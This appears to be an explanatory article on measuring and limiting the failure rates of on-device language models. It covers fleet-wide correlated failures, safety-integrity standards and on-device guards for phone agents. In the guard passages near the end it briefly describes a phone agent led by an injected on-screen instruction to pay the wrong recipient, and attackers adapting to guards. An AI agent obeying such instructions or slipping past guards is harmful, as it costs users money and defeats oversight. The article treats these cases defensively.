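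The phone also slowed from 31.2 to 21.4 tokens per second over the run as its battery warmed from 33 to 43 °C. The later tasks needed much longer answers, which also contributed to the slowdown, but speed still fell from 26.0 to 15.4 tokens per second in a comparison with identical prompts and settings. If the requirement includes a time limit, a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. Memory can cause failures too. With other apps open, the test app would not load a 2.6-billion-parameter model because the phone had too little free memory.

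These results come from a single phone, but Michelson and colleagues found much the same in a larger test. They ran one 4-bit file of another 2.6-billion-parameter model on a Mac and on a small robotics board. The Mac scored 69.3 percent and the board 68.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, but the two machines gave different answers to 224 of the 1,999 questions. Only the Mac was right on 79 of these, only the board was right on 59, and the two gave different wrong answers on the other 86. The machines therefore agreed on pass or fail for 93 percent of the questions, close to the result for the phone and the server. Michelson and colleagues reran 20 of the disagreements three times on each machine, and all 20 recurred every time.

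A test on another machine can give a good estimate of the overall failure rate without identifying which requests will fail on the device. If a few requests matter most, such as questions about overdoses, the maker has to test those on the device itself.

The software that runs the model, called the inference engine, can matter more than the chip. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) converted the same model weights to 4 bits for two popular engines. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on sorting requests into 151 categories. One model scored 0.767 with the first engine's format and 0.659 with the second engine's default, and another scored 0.538 and 0.351. Finer rounding for the second engine closed most or all of the gap.

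Changing the hardware does not always change a model's answers. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), moving text classifiers between a graphics chip and an ordinary server processor changed no labels in 128 comparisons for each of two model families. By the rule of three, the labels could still change in up to about 2 percent of cases. Results can also vary among servers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites accuracy swings of up to 9 percent depending on the type and number of graphics chips and how many requests they process together.

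### What changes after release

A test measures how often a model fails on cases the tester chose, which may differ from what users ask after release. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of English requests and 8 percent of Hindi requests, and 2 percent of all requests are in Hindi. The overall failure rate is 1.1 percent. If the phone that runs the model then sells well in India and the Hindi share rises to 30 percent, the overall rate rises to 3.1 percent, although the model is no worse in either language. To recalculate the overall rate for the new mix, the maker needs a separate failure rate for each language.

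Recalculating the failure rate doesn't help with requests unlike any in the test, such as questions about a medicine approved after the model's training ended. Huang and colleagues argue that quantization makes this problem worse, because rounding makes a model's decisions less stable when its inputs shift.

An operating-system update can also change a model's answers or stop it from running, because the update can replace the inference engine or the driver for the graphics chip. In the *Mobile AI Factory* tests, an older OnePlus phone had a driver that lacked functions a newer engine needed, so none of the Qwen3.5 models could use its graphics chip with that engine. Many updates probably change nothing. Shekar and colleagues repeated a picture test five days later with a newer version of their app and got the same 40 answers. But 40 unchanged answers are still consistent with changes in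 up to about 7 percent of cases, so a maker has to repeat the test after an update, on its own phones or with test jobs sent to phones in use.

### Failures that every device shares

Most simple calculations treat failures as independent, but failures on phones that run the same model are not. Suppose 10,000 phones run a model that fails on one question in a hundred, and each day all their owners ask the same question about that day's news. If failures were independent, about 100 phones would give a wrong answer each day, almost always between 70 and 130. If the phones respond identically, then on average no phone fails on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 10,000 give the same wrong answer. The average failure rate is 1 percent in both cases, but a maker that planned for 100 complaints a day would be unprepared for 10,000.

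Shared failures also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a maker runs the same 500 questions on all 10,000 phones and finds no failures. If the maker counts 5 million trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.00006 percent on the failure rate. But if every phone gives the same 500 answers, the test has only 500 trials, and the upper bound is 0.6 percent.

Identical devices cannot reliably correct each other by voting. If three sensors fail independently, each 1 percent of the time, at least two fail at once only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if all three run the same model on the same input, they all fail at once 1 percent of the time.

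Using different software on each device helps less than expected. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing may not reveal this. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

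Real fleets fall between the two extremes. Phones have different chips and engines, and many chat apps choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can fail on one phone and succeed on another. Still, the Mac and the robotics board gave identical answers to eight of every nine questions, and many of those identical answers were wrong.

### What makers publish

A useful failure rate has to apply to a specific setup. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) defines the unit of deployment as the model revision, its quantization, the engine build, the template that formats the conversation, the context settings and the app that uses the model. A failure rate should be published with all of these details, along with the device, the cases, the judge and the uncertainty. The table compares an example of such a report, for an invented model, with the results Apple published for AFM 3 Core in June 2026.

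| | Invented example | Apple's AFM 3 Core |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, 4-bit, on a named engine and two named phones, cool and hot | A beta-stage model that Apple was still improving |
| Cases | 3,000 requests from real uses, 500 in each of six languages | Text prompts in four language groups and image prompts in English; no number given |
| Judge | Two outside graders, with their rate of disagreement | In-house graders |
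| Result | 30 failures, or 1.0% of requests (95% interval 0.7–1.4%) | Graders preferred it on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor on 23.3% |
| Dangerous failures | None, so an upper bound of 0.1% | No figure |

Readers can't calculate a failure rate from Apple's percentages, because a new model can win a comparison by making fewer mistakes or by writing more clearly, and a grader can prefer the better of two wrong answers. The same preference figures could result from failures dropping from 40 to 20 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. For dictation, Apple again reported preferences, 44.7 percent for the new system and 17.6 percent for the old one, rather than the share of words transcribed wrongly, which would be a natural failure rate.

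Preferences help Apple decide whether a new model is an improvement, which may be why it collects them. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), also described quality by comparison, stating that the on-device model matched or surpassed open models of similar size. In June 2026, Apple promised another technical report with benchmarks for later that summer. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article written after that announcement, noted that Apple had not yet published any benchmarks for the new models. But Apple's graders already assess truthfulness, so it could probably publish the share of answers that fail on that measure, and the number of prompts, without a new test.

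## What failure rate is acceptable

A failure rate alone does not show how much harm a model will do. The harm also depends on how many devices run the model, how often people use it, how bad its mistakes are and whether anyone notices them in time. Multiplying these gives the expected number of harmful failures:

harmful failures per day = devices × uses per device per day × failure rate × share of failures that are serious × chance that nobody catches them

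Suppose 100 million phones each generate 20 summaries a day, or 2 billion in total. If 2 percent of the summaries are wrong, and 5 percent of those errors are serious (such as reporting that a living person has died), then 1 summary in 1,000 contains a serious error, or 2 million a day. If readers catch nine in ten of these by opening the original, 200,000 a day still mislead someone.

The owner of one phone would hardly notice the errors, getting a serious one about once in 50 days and being misled by one about once in 500. An owner deciding whether to turn summaries on can reasonably consider that personal risk, but a maker or regulator has to consider the total, which grows with the number of phones even if the model stays the same. A trial on 10,000 phones would produce only 200 serious errors a day.

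It is easy to overestimate how many errors people catch. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells engineers to assume that an industrial operator will fail to act correctly 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may assume 1 in 100 at best. Someone glancing at a summary on a phone has no training and often no reason to doubt it, so nine in ten is a generous guess for the share of errors they will catch.

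### Why rare events cause false alarms

Some models watch for a rare event, such as a car crash or a request for dangerous instructions. Sensitivity is the share of real events that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of ordinary cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the event occurs in 1 of 100,000 cases, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. In 10 million cases, it would give roughly these results:

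| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No event | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms are real, or 0.9 percent. The detector is wrong about an ordinary case just once in 1,000, but there are 100,000 times as many ordinary cases as events. In general:

share of alarms that are real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, b is the share of cases that are real events, and f is the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1 percent. To make half the alarms real, the maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110,000. Running the detector only when the event is more likely can also help. If a crash detector runs only in moving cars, and this raises b to 1 in 1,000, 47 percent of its alarms are real.

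A guard model with the original figures, checking 2 billion requests a day, would block 18,000 dangerous requests, miss 2,000 and wrongly block 2 million. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An extra tap delays the user by a second, while an automatic emergency call can take a dispatcher away from a real emergency, as false calls from phones and watches have done. A detector therefore needs one limit for missed detections and another for false alarms.

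### Safety levels for machines

For decades, engineers have set numerical limits on how often a machine's safety functions can fail dangerously. A safety function keeps a machine safe in a particular hazard. For example, a circuit might stop a robot arm when someone opens its gate. A failure is dangerous if it can lead to injury or other serious harm if nothing else stops it.

Two scales for acceptable failure rates are common. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland, a professional body, lists the range of failure rates for each level. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, has five performance levels (PLs), and its current edition (ISO, 2023) relates them to the SILs.

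| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | 1 to 11 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 11 to 38 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 38 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

If a machine needs a safety function no more than once a year, engineers count failures per demand instead. SIL 1 then means failing between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

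The summary model makes a serious error once per 1,200 hours on each phone, over 80 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. This rate does not rule it out for summaries, because nobody relies on a summary to prevent an injury. But it shows that an ordinary language model is far less reliable than engineers expect an emergency stop to be.

A machine builder chooses a performance level (PL) by considering three factors, which the sensor maker SICK lists in *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*: whether an injury would normally heal or would be permanent or fatal, whether people are near the hazard often or for long, and whether they can avoid the harm. A mechanical arm needs PL d if it could crush a hand and works beside people all day, but moves slowly enough for them to get out of the way. If they could not get out of the way, it would need PL e.

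For industrial robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 supplies default levels. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists PL d for stops triggered by a protective device and for the function that keeps a robot at reduced speed, and PL c for the emergency stop button. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), PL b is enough for the weakest robots, whose arms weigh up to 10 kg, move at no more than 250 mm per second and push with no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Hartmann and colleagues call the table of default levels binding. But IBF Solutions, whose article is by a member of the robot standards committee, calls it informative and explains that a designer can depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment.

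### What the levels assume about parts

The calculations behind these levels start with parts that wear out, such as relays. Testing many relays shows how long one typically lasts before it fails dangerously. The engineer then considers whether there is a backup, what share of dangerous failures the machine detects by itself, and how often one cause disables several parts at once.

Suppose two stop circuits each fail on 1 demand in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. If 2 percent of each circuit's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power surge, both fail together on about 3 demands in 10,000. Two copies of the same language model, each with the same 1 in 100 failure rate, would fail together on near 1 demand in 100.

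Engineers distinguish random failures, such as a relay wearing out, from systematic ones. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing, procedures or similar factors. A language model's wrong answer usually fits that definition, because nothing in the phone has broken and the same input will often produce the same mistake.

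In ordinary software, engineers limit systematic failures by writing a specification, checking the code against it and documenting each step, with stricter methods for higher safety integrity levels (SILs). This is hard to do with machine learning, because a model's behavior comes from training data and nobody has a complete specification to check it against. So a low measured error rate is not enough to give a model a SIL.

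### Standards for machine learning in late 2026

No general safety standard yet provides a finished set of requirements for machine learning in a safety function. ISO/IEC noted in 2024 that mature safety standards did not cover AI and that some prohibited it. Since then, standards bodies have made more progress on cars than on other machines.

| Standard | Applies to | Status | Machine learning |
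|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety functions in general | Out since January 2024 | Guidance without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Safety functions in general | Committee draft in October 2026 | Will add requirements |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Electronic safety systems | Voting on Part 1 closed in November 2026 | Draft covers some kinds |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Out since December 2024 | Sets out how to argue that an AI system is safe |
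| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Out since February 2025 | Not among the main changes |

The 2024 ISO/IEC report classifies an AI system by what it does and by how well existing methods can check it. At usage level A1, the AI is part of a safety function and can make that function's decisions. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it is separated well enough to have no effect. Other levels cover AI that only monitors or diagnoses a safety system and AI that engineers use only during development. Existing standards are sufficient for technology in class I, partly sufficient for class II and insufficient for class III. A large language model probably belongs in class III, since nobody can trace its answers to a specification.

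TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. The German standards body DIN, on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, describes the specification's first part as a companion to existing safety standards. The comment period on the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described the specification as a committee draft in October.

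The draft scope of the new edition of IEC 61508, given in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software directly and class II software in combination with TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note, which says that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs such software. A robot maker could therefore advertise a processor with a SIL even though the model running on it has none. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists Part 1 as in development after the November vote. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the new edition is expected in early 2027.

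Car makers use ISO/PAS 8800 with two older standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. An example would be a camera system that overlooks a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, titled *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), asks for a documented argument that the AI system is safe, and it discusses qualitative reasoning alongside numerical targets. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) judges it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars, but finds that the standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for a part on definitions and a part on general requirements.

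The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) lists cybersecurity, robot classes and work beside people among the main changes to the standard, but not machine learning. The standard also excludes robots for the home, healthcare and serving the public, so its force limits and default levels do not apply to a household robot.

For now, the practical solution is to keep the model out of the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues designed a model that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, so that operators can act early. If the hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, a separate system that uses conventional logic and no AI shuts down the refueling, whatever the model predicts.

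Flehmig and colleagues assign their model to usage level D, but level C seems more accurate. ISO/IEC's level C includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecasts are meant to help operators avoid shutdowns. The distinction matters if the forecasts are poor. A shutdown system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and has to act once in ten years will fail to stop a dangerous leak about once in 10,000 years. If operators trust overly optimistic forecasts and the system has to act every year, it will fail once in 1,000 years, even though nobody has changed it.

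### Principles for setting a limit

ISO/IEC defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a particular setting, given what current technology can achieve. The definition does not specify who has to accept the risk or why. There are several competing answers, and each gives a poor result in some cases.

A fixed numerical limit is clear and treats every maker alike. Railway engineers use one called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a new system to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. For a product with 100 million users, this would permit 1,000 deaths a year, which no phone maker could defend. A limit of one death a year among all those users would be too strict to verify by testing the model. Supporters can reply that a limit is only a ceiling, and that a maker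 who could easily do better still should. Engineers can also apply a strict limit to a simple protective part, whose failures they understand much better than a model's.

British safety law instead requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means a maker must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a better check on medicine doses costs $2 million and prevents harm worth $1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the check, but this principle would probably require it, because twice the benefit is not a grossly disproportionate cost. Large makers also have to do more under this principle, because a check costs about as much to develop for 1 million phones as for 100 million but prevents more harm on the larger number. It would also be hard to justify shipping a quantized model that has lost its refusals,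 since Chen and colleagues restored most of them in 1.2 hours on a graphics processor.

The maker usually estimates the costs itself, which is a problem. It can also choose a phone with little memory and then argue that a better guard model does not fit. An outside reviewer can reject that argument because the maker could have chosen different hardware or left the feature out.

It may seem fairer to compare the model with the person or tool it replaces. French engineers call this standard "globalement au moins aussi bon," or at least as good overall, and Kalra and Paddock similarly measured self-driving cars against human drivers. But an overall rate can hide worse results for some users. Suppose an old translation tool fails on 2 percent of requests in every language, and a new model fails on 1 percent in English and 8 percent in Hindi. If 5 percent of requests are in Hindi and the rest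 are in English, the new model fails on 1.35 percent overall, so it passes the comparison even though Hindi speakers get four times as many failures as before. The maker can fix this by requiring the model to be at least as good for each group and each serious kind of failure, though that takes much more testing.

A higher failure rate is often acceptable for offline health and emergency features, since the alternative may be no help at all. Suppose an injury kills 10 in 100 people who get no help, correct advice halves that risk, and harmful advice doubles it. A model that gives correct advice 80 percent of the time, useless advice 15 percent and harmful advice 5 percent would reduce deaths to 6.5 in 100. Under these assumptions, a model reduces deaths as long as it gives correct advice more than twice as often as harmful advice.

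But people usually have some alternative, such as a first-aid leaflet, a neighbor or a phone signal a short walk away. If a nurse on the phone would reduce the deaths to 5 in 100, consulting the same model instead of calling leads to more deaths. The best solution is for the app to check for a connection, offer the call first and give its own advice only if the call fails.

Some people think no failure rate is acceptable for the worst harms, such as sexual images of children or help with a weapon that could kill thousands. But a literal limit of zero would keep every capable model off the market, because no test can show that a failure never happens. A guard strict enough to catch every attempt would also block many harmless requests. The principle works better as a rule for makers' decisions, under which they do not weigh these harms against a product's benefits or release a model with a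 known way to cause them. In a few cases, a maker can guarantee zero failures by removing an ability. For example, an assistant with no access to the payment function cannot send money.

A maker can combine these principles by first removing abilities that are not worth any risk and setting a limit on the risk of death and serious injury. It can then compare the model with what each group of users would otherwise have, and keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A maker that claims users would otherwise have no service should have to show this for each place and use.

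### What moves the threshold

The same error rate can be acceptable in one product and reckless in another. The severity of the harm matters most, followed closely by whether it can be undone. An error that the user can see before it takes effect is much less dangerous than a hidden one. The user's consent also matters, but only if they knew roughly how often the model fails. It also matters who is harmed, because users can turn off a feature they chose, but someone falsely accused of a crime in a summary had no say in its use.

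The limits in this table are rough judgments based on those factors, apart from the robot arm's, which follows PL d.

| Use | Likely serious harm | Can the user see the error in time? | Who bears the harm? | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text suggestion | Embarrassing message; user can delete it first | Yes, before sending | Mostly the user, who chose the feature | 1 poor suggestion in 10 |
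| News summary | False belief or damaged reputation; corrections may not reach every reader | Only by opening the article | Readers, and people in the news who never agreed | 1 serious error in 100,000 |
| Medical warning | Untreated illness, possibly fatal | Not if the warning never comes | The user, who may overestimate the detector | 1 missed event in 10 if nothing else would have caught it; 1 false alarm per user per year |
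| Payment | Lost money, sometimes recoverable | Yes, if the app shows the amount and recipient first | The account holder | 1 wrong draft in 1,000; no payment without confirmation |
| Robot arm | Crushed hand, possibly permanent | Rarely | Coworkers and visitors, who may not have agreed | 1 dangerous failure per million hours in the separate protective function |

The limit for news summaries is a hundred times stricter than the rate in the opening example, but it would still allow 20,000 serious errors a day on 100 million phones. A maker could show that it meets the limit if people checked 300,000 summaries and found no serious errors, which would take 5,000 hours at one summary a minute. If 20,000 errors a day is too many, the maker can turn off news summaries and keep summaries of personal messages.

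The medical limit allows many missed events because the user would otherwise have had no warning. That reasoning fails if people stop seeing a doctor because their watch has not alerted them. The maker therefore has to tell users how often the detector misses an event. ISO/IEC ranks information for users last among ways to reduce risk, after safer design and protective devices, so a notice that AI can make mistakes should not be the main safeguard.

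For the robot arm, the maximum failure rate applies to the force limit or emergency stop. The model can drop objects far more often than that, as long as its mistakes cannot disable these protections and do not require them to act too often.

The payment limit depends on people reading the confirmation screen. Suppose 10 million phones each make one assisted payment a week, and the model gets the amount or recipient wrong in 1 in 1,000 drafts. That produces 10,000 wrong drafts a week. If users are as reliable as HSE's typical operator, they stop 9,000 and send 1,000. If they get used to tapping "confirm" without looking, nearly all 10,000 go through.

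## Checks that run on the device

If a model fails too often for its intended use, the maker can add checks around it. A request usually meets them in this order:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Memory and delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the task | The developer's design | A smaller job for the model | Saves time | The remaining job is still too hard |
| Fixed output format | The model's options for the next token | Only the options that fit the format | Very little of either | The format is right but the content is wrong |
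| Declining when unsure | An answer and a confidence score | The answer or nothing | Little, unless the model answers several times | The model is confidently wrong |
| Guard model | A request, answer or proposed action | Allow or block | Up to several GB and several seconds | Missed detections and false alarms |
| User confirmation | A proposed action | Yes or no | A few seconds of the user's time | The user approves without reading |
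| Hand-off | A request the device cannot handle reliably | An answer from a server or a person | Little memory, but needs a connection | No connection, or private data leaves the device |

### Giving the model less to do

Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, describes building an Android word-guessing game in five days. The game runs Gemma 4 E2B on phones with plenty of memory and Qwen3 0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, on others. At first, the model did almost everything. It chose the hidden word, gave it a category, rated its difficulty and rarity, and wrote five hints, all in JSON, a structured text format that apps can read. Five kinds of failure followed:

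- **Broken format:** The model wrapped its JSON in extra formatting marks or translated the field names, so the app could not read the result.
- **Broken rules:** It chose words of the wrong length or in the wrong language, repeated earlier words, and put the answer in the hints.
- **Declining quality:** Hints became repetitive after about three puzzles in one conversation with Qwen3, and after five to seven with Gemma.
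- **Delay:** Preparing the first seven puzzles kept the player waiting for one to three minutes.
- **Differences between models:** A prompt that suited one model could give worse results with another, so each model needed its own testing.

Word length was the hardest problem to fix. Oliveira estimates that 30 to 50 percent of the early words had the wrong number of letters. Firmer instructions, with an example of a word that the app would reject, lowered this to 10 to 15 percent. The rate fell to zero only when the words came from a prepared list instead of the model. These figures are a developer's estimates from daily work, but the zero hardly needs a controlled test, since the list contains only words of known length.

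| Job | First design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the word | Model | Prepared list, checked by a script |
| Setting the difficulty | Model's rating from 1 to 5 | Number of letters |
| Category and rarity | Model | Dropped |
| Writing hints | Five from the model | Three from the model |
| When the model fails | Try again | Fixed hints, such as the number of letters |

Removing fields helps because one bad field can spoil the whole output. If each field is right 85 percent of the time and errors are independent, all seven fields of a puzzle are right only 32 percent of the time, but two fields are both right 72 percent of the time. Producing fewer fields was also much faster, at one to two seconds per puzzle.

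The model can still write a misleading hint, because code can easily check whether a hint contains the answer but not whether the hint is true. The approach also depends on a good substitute for the model. A word game can fall back on "It has 5 letters," and a first-aid app could fall back on a leaflet, but a general assistant has no list of answers to every question.

### Forcing a fixed format

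Oliveira asked for JSON in the prompt and used ordinary code to repair the outputs. Even after the prompt forbade extra formatting marks, 20 to 30 percent of outputs had them. The code removed the marks and searched for anything that looked like JSON. If the field names were wrong, it guessed each field's role from its contents, treating a list of texts as the hints and the first short text as the word.

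Code that repairs a model's output can turn an obvious failure into a hidden one. If the model wrote the category "animal" before the word "gato," the code would make "animal" the answer to the puzzle.

Constrained decoding is a more reliable method. Oliveira did not use it but expects it would eliminate format failures. Before the model picks each token, the inference engine rules out every token that would break the format. If the only permitted field name is "hints," the model cannot write "pistas" instead. This takes little extra memory or time, because the model has already scored all the tokens.

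The format can also limit the content. For example, a payment app could allow only names from the user's contacts in the recipient field, which would stop the model from inventing a recipient but not from choosing the wrong one. Constrained decoding would not have fixed all the broken tool calls in the Pixel 10a test, because a call cut off at the output limit is still incomplete and a wrong value such as "202026" is still a valid number.

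### Declining when unsure

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. The simplest way to measure confidence is to have the model state it as a number with its answer, which adds only a few tokens. Other methods use the probabilities the model gave its tokens, or train a small classifier to predict whether the answer is right. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a comparison of eight methods for small models on devices. In that comparison, classifiers and token probabilities worked better than stated confidence.

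Another option is to ask the same question several times. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree:

H = −Σ q × log₂ q

Here q is the share of answers in each group. For five answers, H is 0 if all agree, 0.72 if four agree and one differs, and 1.37 if three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other. But five answers take about five times as long as one. *Routing Without Training* (2026) rewords the question each time and stops early if it has enough evidence.

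Agreement is only a weak sign of truth, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested an agreement check on 400 answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, 64 of which contained invented claims. Given one bad answer and one good one, the check would rate the bad one as less consistent 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

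Whatever the measure, the maker has to choose a threshold below which the model declines. A higher threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more questions unanswered. Suppose a maker tests a model on 1,000 questions that it did not use to train or tune the model, and wants at most 10 percent of the answers users see to be wrong:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Upper bound |
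|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 23% |
| 50 | 800 | 96 | 12% | 15% |
| 70 | 600 | 42 | 7% | 9.7% |
| 90 | 300 | 9 | 3% | 6% |

The maker should choose 70, the lowest threshold whose upper bound is under 10 percent. If 70 were the only threshold tested, its 42 errors in 600 answers would give a 95 percent upper bound of about 9 percent. Testing four thresholds gives the maker four chances of being misled by luck, so the bounds in the table divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the four thresholds. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of correction to set thresholds for stated confidence.

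A small test set cannot support such a limit. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* sets its threshold at the average disagreement among correct answers, using 15 examples from each dataset. That may be a useful rule of thumb, but even if all 15 answers were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 18 percent.

### Deciding which actions to carry out

The same method works for phone agents, which are models that operate apps by tapping, typing and swiping. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard model that scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 1, based on the user's request, the current screen and the recent history. The phone carries out actions that score at or below a threshold. For the rest, another model recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or stopping.

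To set the threshold, Feng and colleagues choose a limit on harmful actions, α, and score n labeled actions that they kept out of training. They then use the highest threshold that satisfies:

(harmful actions carried out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,075 actions and a limit of 5 percent, the threshold can let through at most 52 harmful actions. The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and the guard lets it through.

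In a test with these numbers, CORA carried out 89.95 percent of proposed actions, and 2.42 percent of all proposed actions were both harmful and carried out. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, that share fell to 0.56 percent, but only 85.77 percent of actions were carried out. The paper calls the 1,075 actions both a calibration pool and a holdout set, so this may not be an independent test of the threshold.

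The guarantee depends on new actions resembling the calibration actions, as if both sets had been drawn at random from the same pool. A new app, a redesigned screen or an attacker who adapts to the guard can break that resemblance. CORA interrupted 0.42 percent of steps in its own harmless test tasks, but on MobileRisk, a collection from other researchers, it raised a false alarm in 54 percent of safe cases. Feng and colleagues describe a version that gives more weight to calibration actions from the apps people use most, but they do not claim that it fully restores the guarantee.

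The limit also applies to the average over all proposed actions, so the rate for one app or user can be much higher. A 5 percent rate is high for an agent, since it means an average of one harmful action per 20-action task.

Later steps can also undo the guarantee. Another comparison, with the same threshold and number of actions, tested the second model, which handles the actions the guard rejects. CORA carried out 36 more actions than in the first test, and the number of harmful ones rose by 35. Harmful actions that were carried out made up 5.67 percent of all actions, above the 5 percent limit. The second model probably released actions the guard had stopped. To keep the guarantee, a maker would have to calibrate the whole system, including whatever happens after a rejection.

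CORA's guard is also built on a 9-billion-parameter model, which would need about 4.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Few phones could hold it alongside an agent.

### Guard models small enough for a phone

*LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes a guard that checks each prompt before the main model sees it. The check added an average of about 135 milliseconds on the phones tested, a delay users would barely notice. But a guard that reads only the prompt cannot catch a dangerous answer to a harmless question.

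SafeShield, built by Zhou and colleagues, adds several checks to a 4-billion-parameter model. It screens the request, identifies what the user wants, searches for relevant documents, and checks the answer before the user sees it. On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, it blocked 88.0 percent of the harmful ones, compared with 69.0 percent for the model alone. It also let through fewer of the harmless ones, 89.5 percent compared with 98.5 percent for the model alone.

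Checking the request first saves time, because a rejected request never reaches the main model. On a set of 400 harmful requests, SafeShield took an average of 0.3 seconds with the input check and 4.0 seconds without it. Zhou and colleagues do not report speeds on a phone, where checking an answer by generating several more would take much longer.

Guarding an agent is harder, because the evidence that an action is wrong may have appeared many screens earlier. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, trained a 2-billion-parameter guard for this purpose. At each step it receives the user's request, the proposed action, the current screen and up to three earlier ones. It also receives its own running record, which has three parts:

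- what the user authorized, including details the agent looked up along the way
- instructions and actions that the user did not authorize
- what the agent has already completed

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Daniel $30, and the agent finds Daniel's number in a chat. Four screens later, it selects a different number in the payment app. The chat has dropped out of the guard's recent history, but the guard can still compare the selected number with the right one in its record. The record also helps when an on-screen message contains an instruction to send money elsewhere, because the guard can store that instruction as unauthorized instead of treating it as the user's request.

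One experiment tested a version of the guard on 35 pairs of identical actions, with one action in each pair authorized and the other not. The guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs when it had the full record, but in only 7 when the record lacked the parts about authorization.

MobileGrail judges separately whether each action is unsafe and whether the guard should block it. An action is unsafe if it would itself cause the violation, such as the final tap that sends the money. The guard may block an action earlier, as soon as the user's request no longer explains what the agent is doing. In the example, selecting the wrong number is still safe because no money has moved, but the guard may already block it. A guard trained with only one label has to label early steps unsafe in order to act early, and it may then block harmless tasks that include the same steps.

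Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 210 recorded tasks with violations and 210 similar tasks without any. The headline accuracy and the headline speed come from different versions of the guard:

| Guard | Violations intercepted | Violations let through | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks blocked | Median delay per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 2-billion model before training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% | Not given |
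| MobileGrail, most accurate version | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% | Not given |
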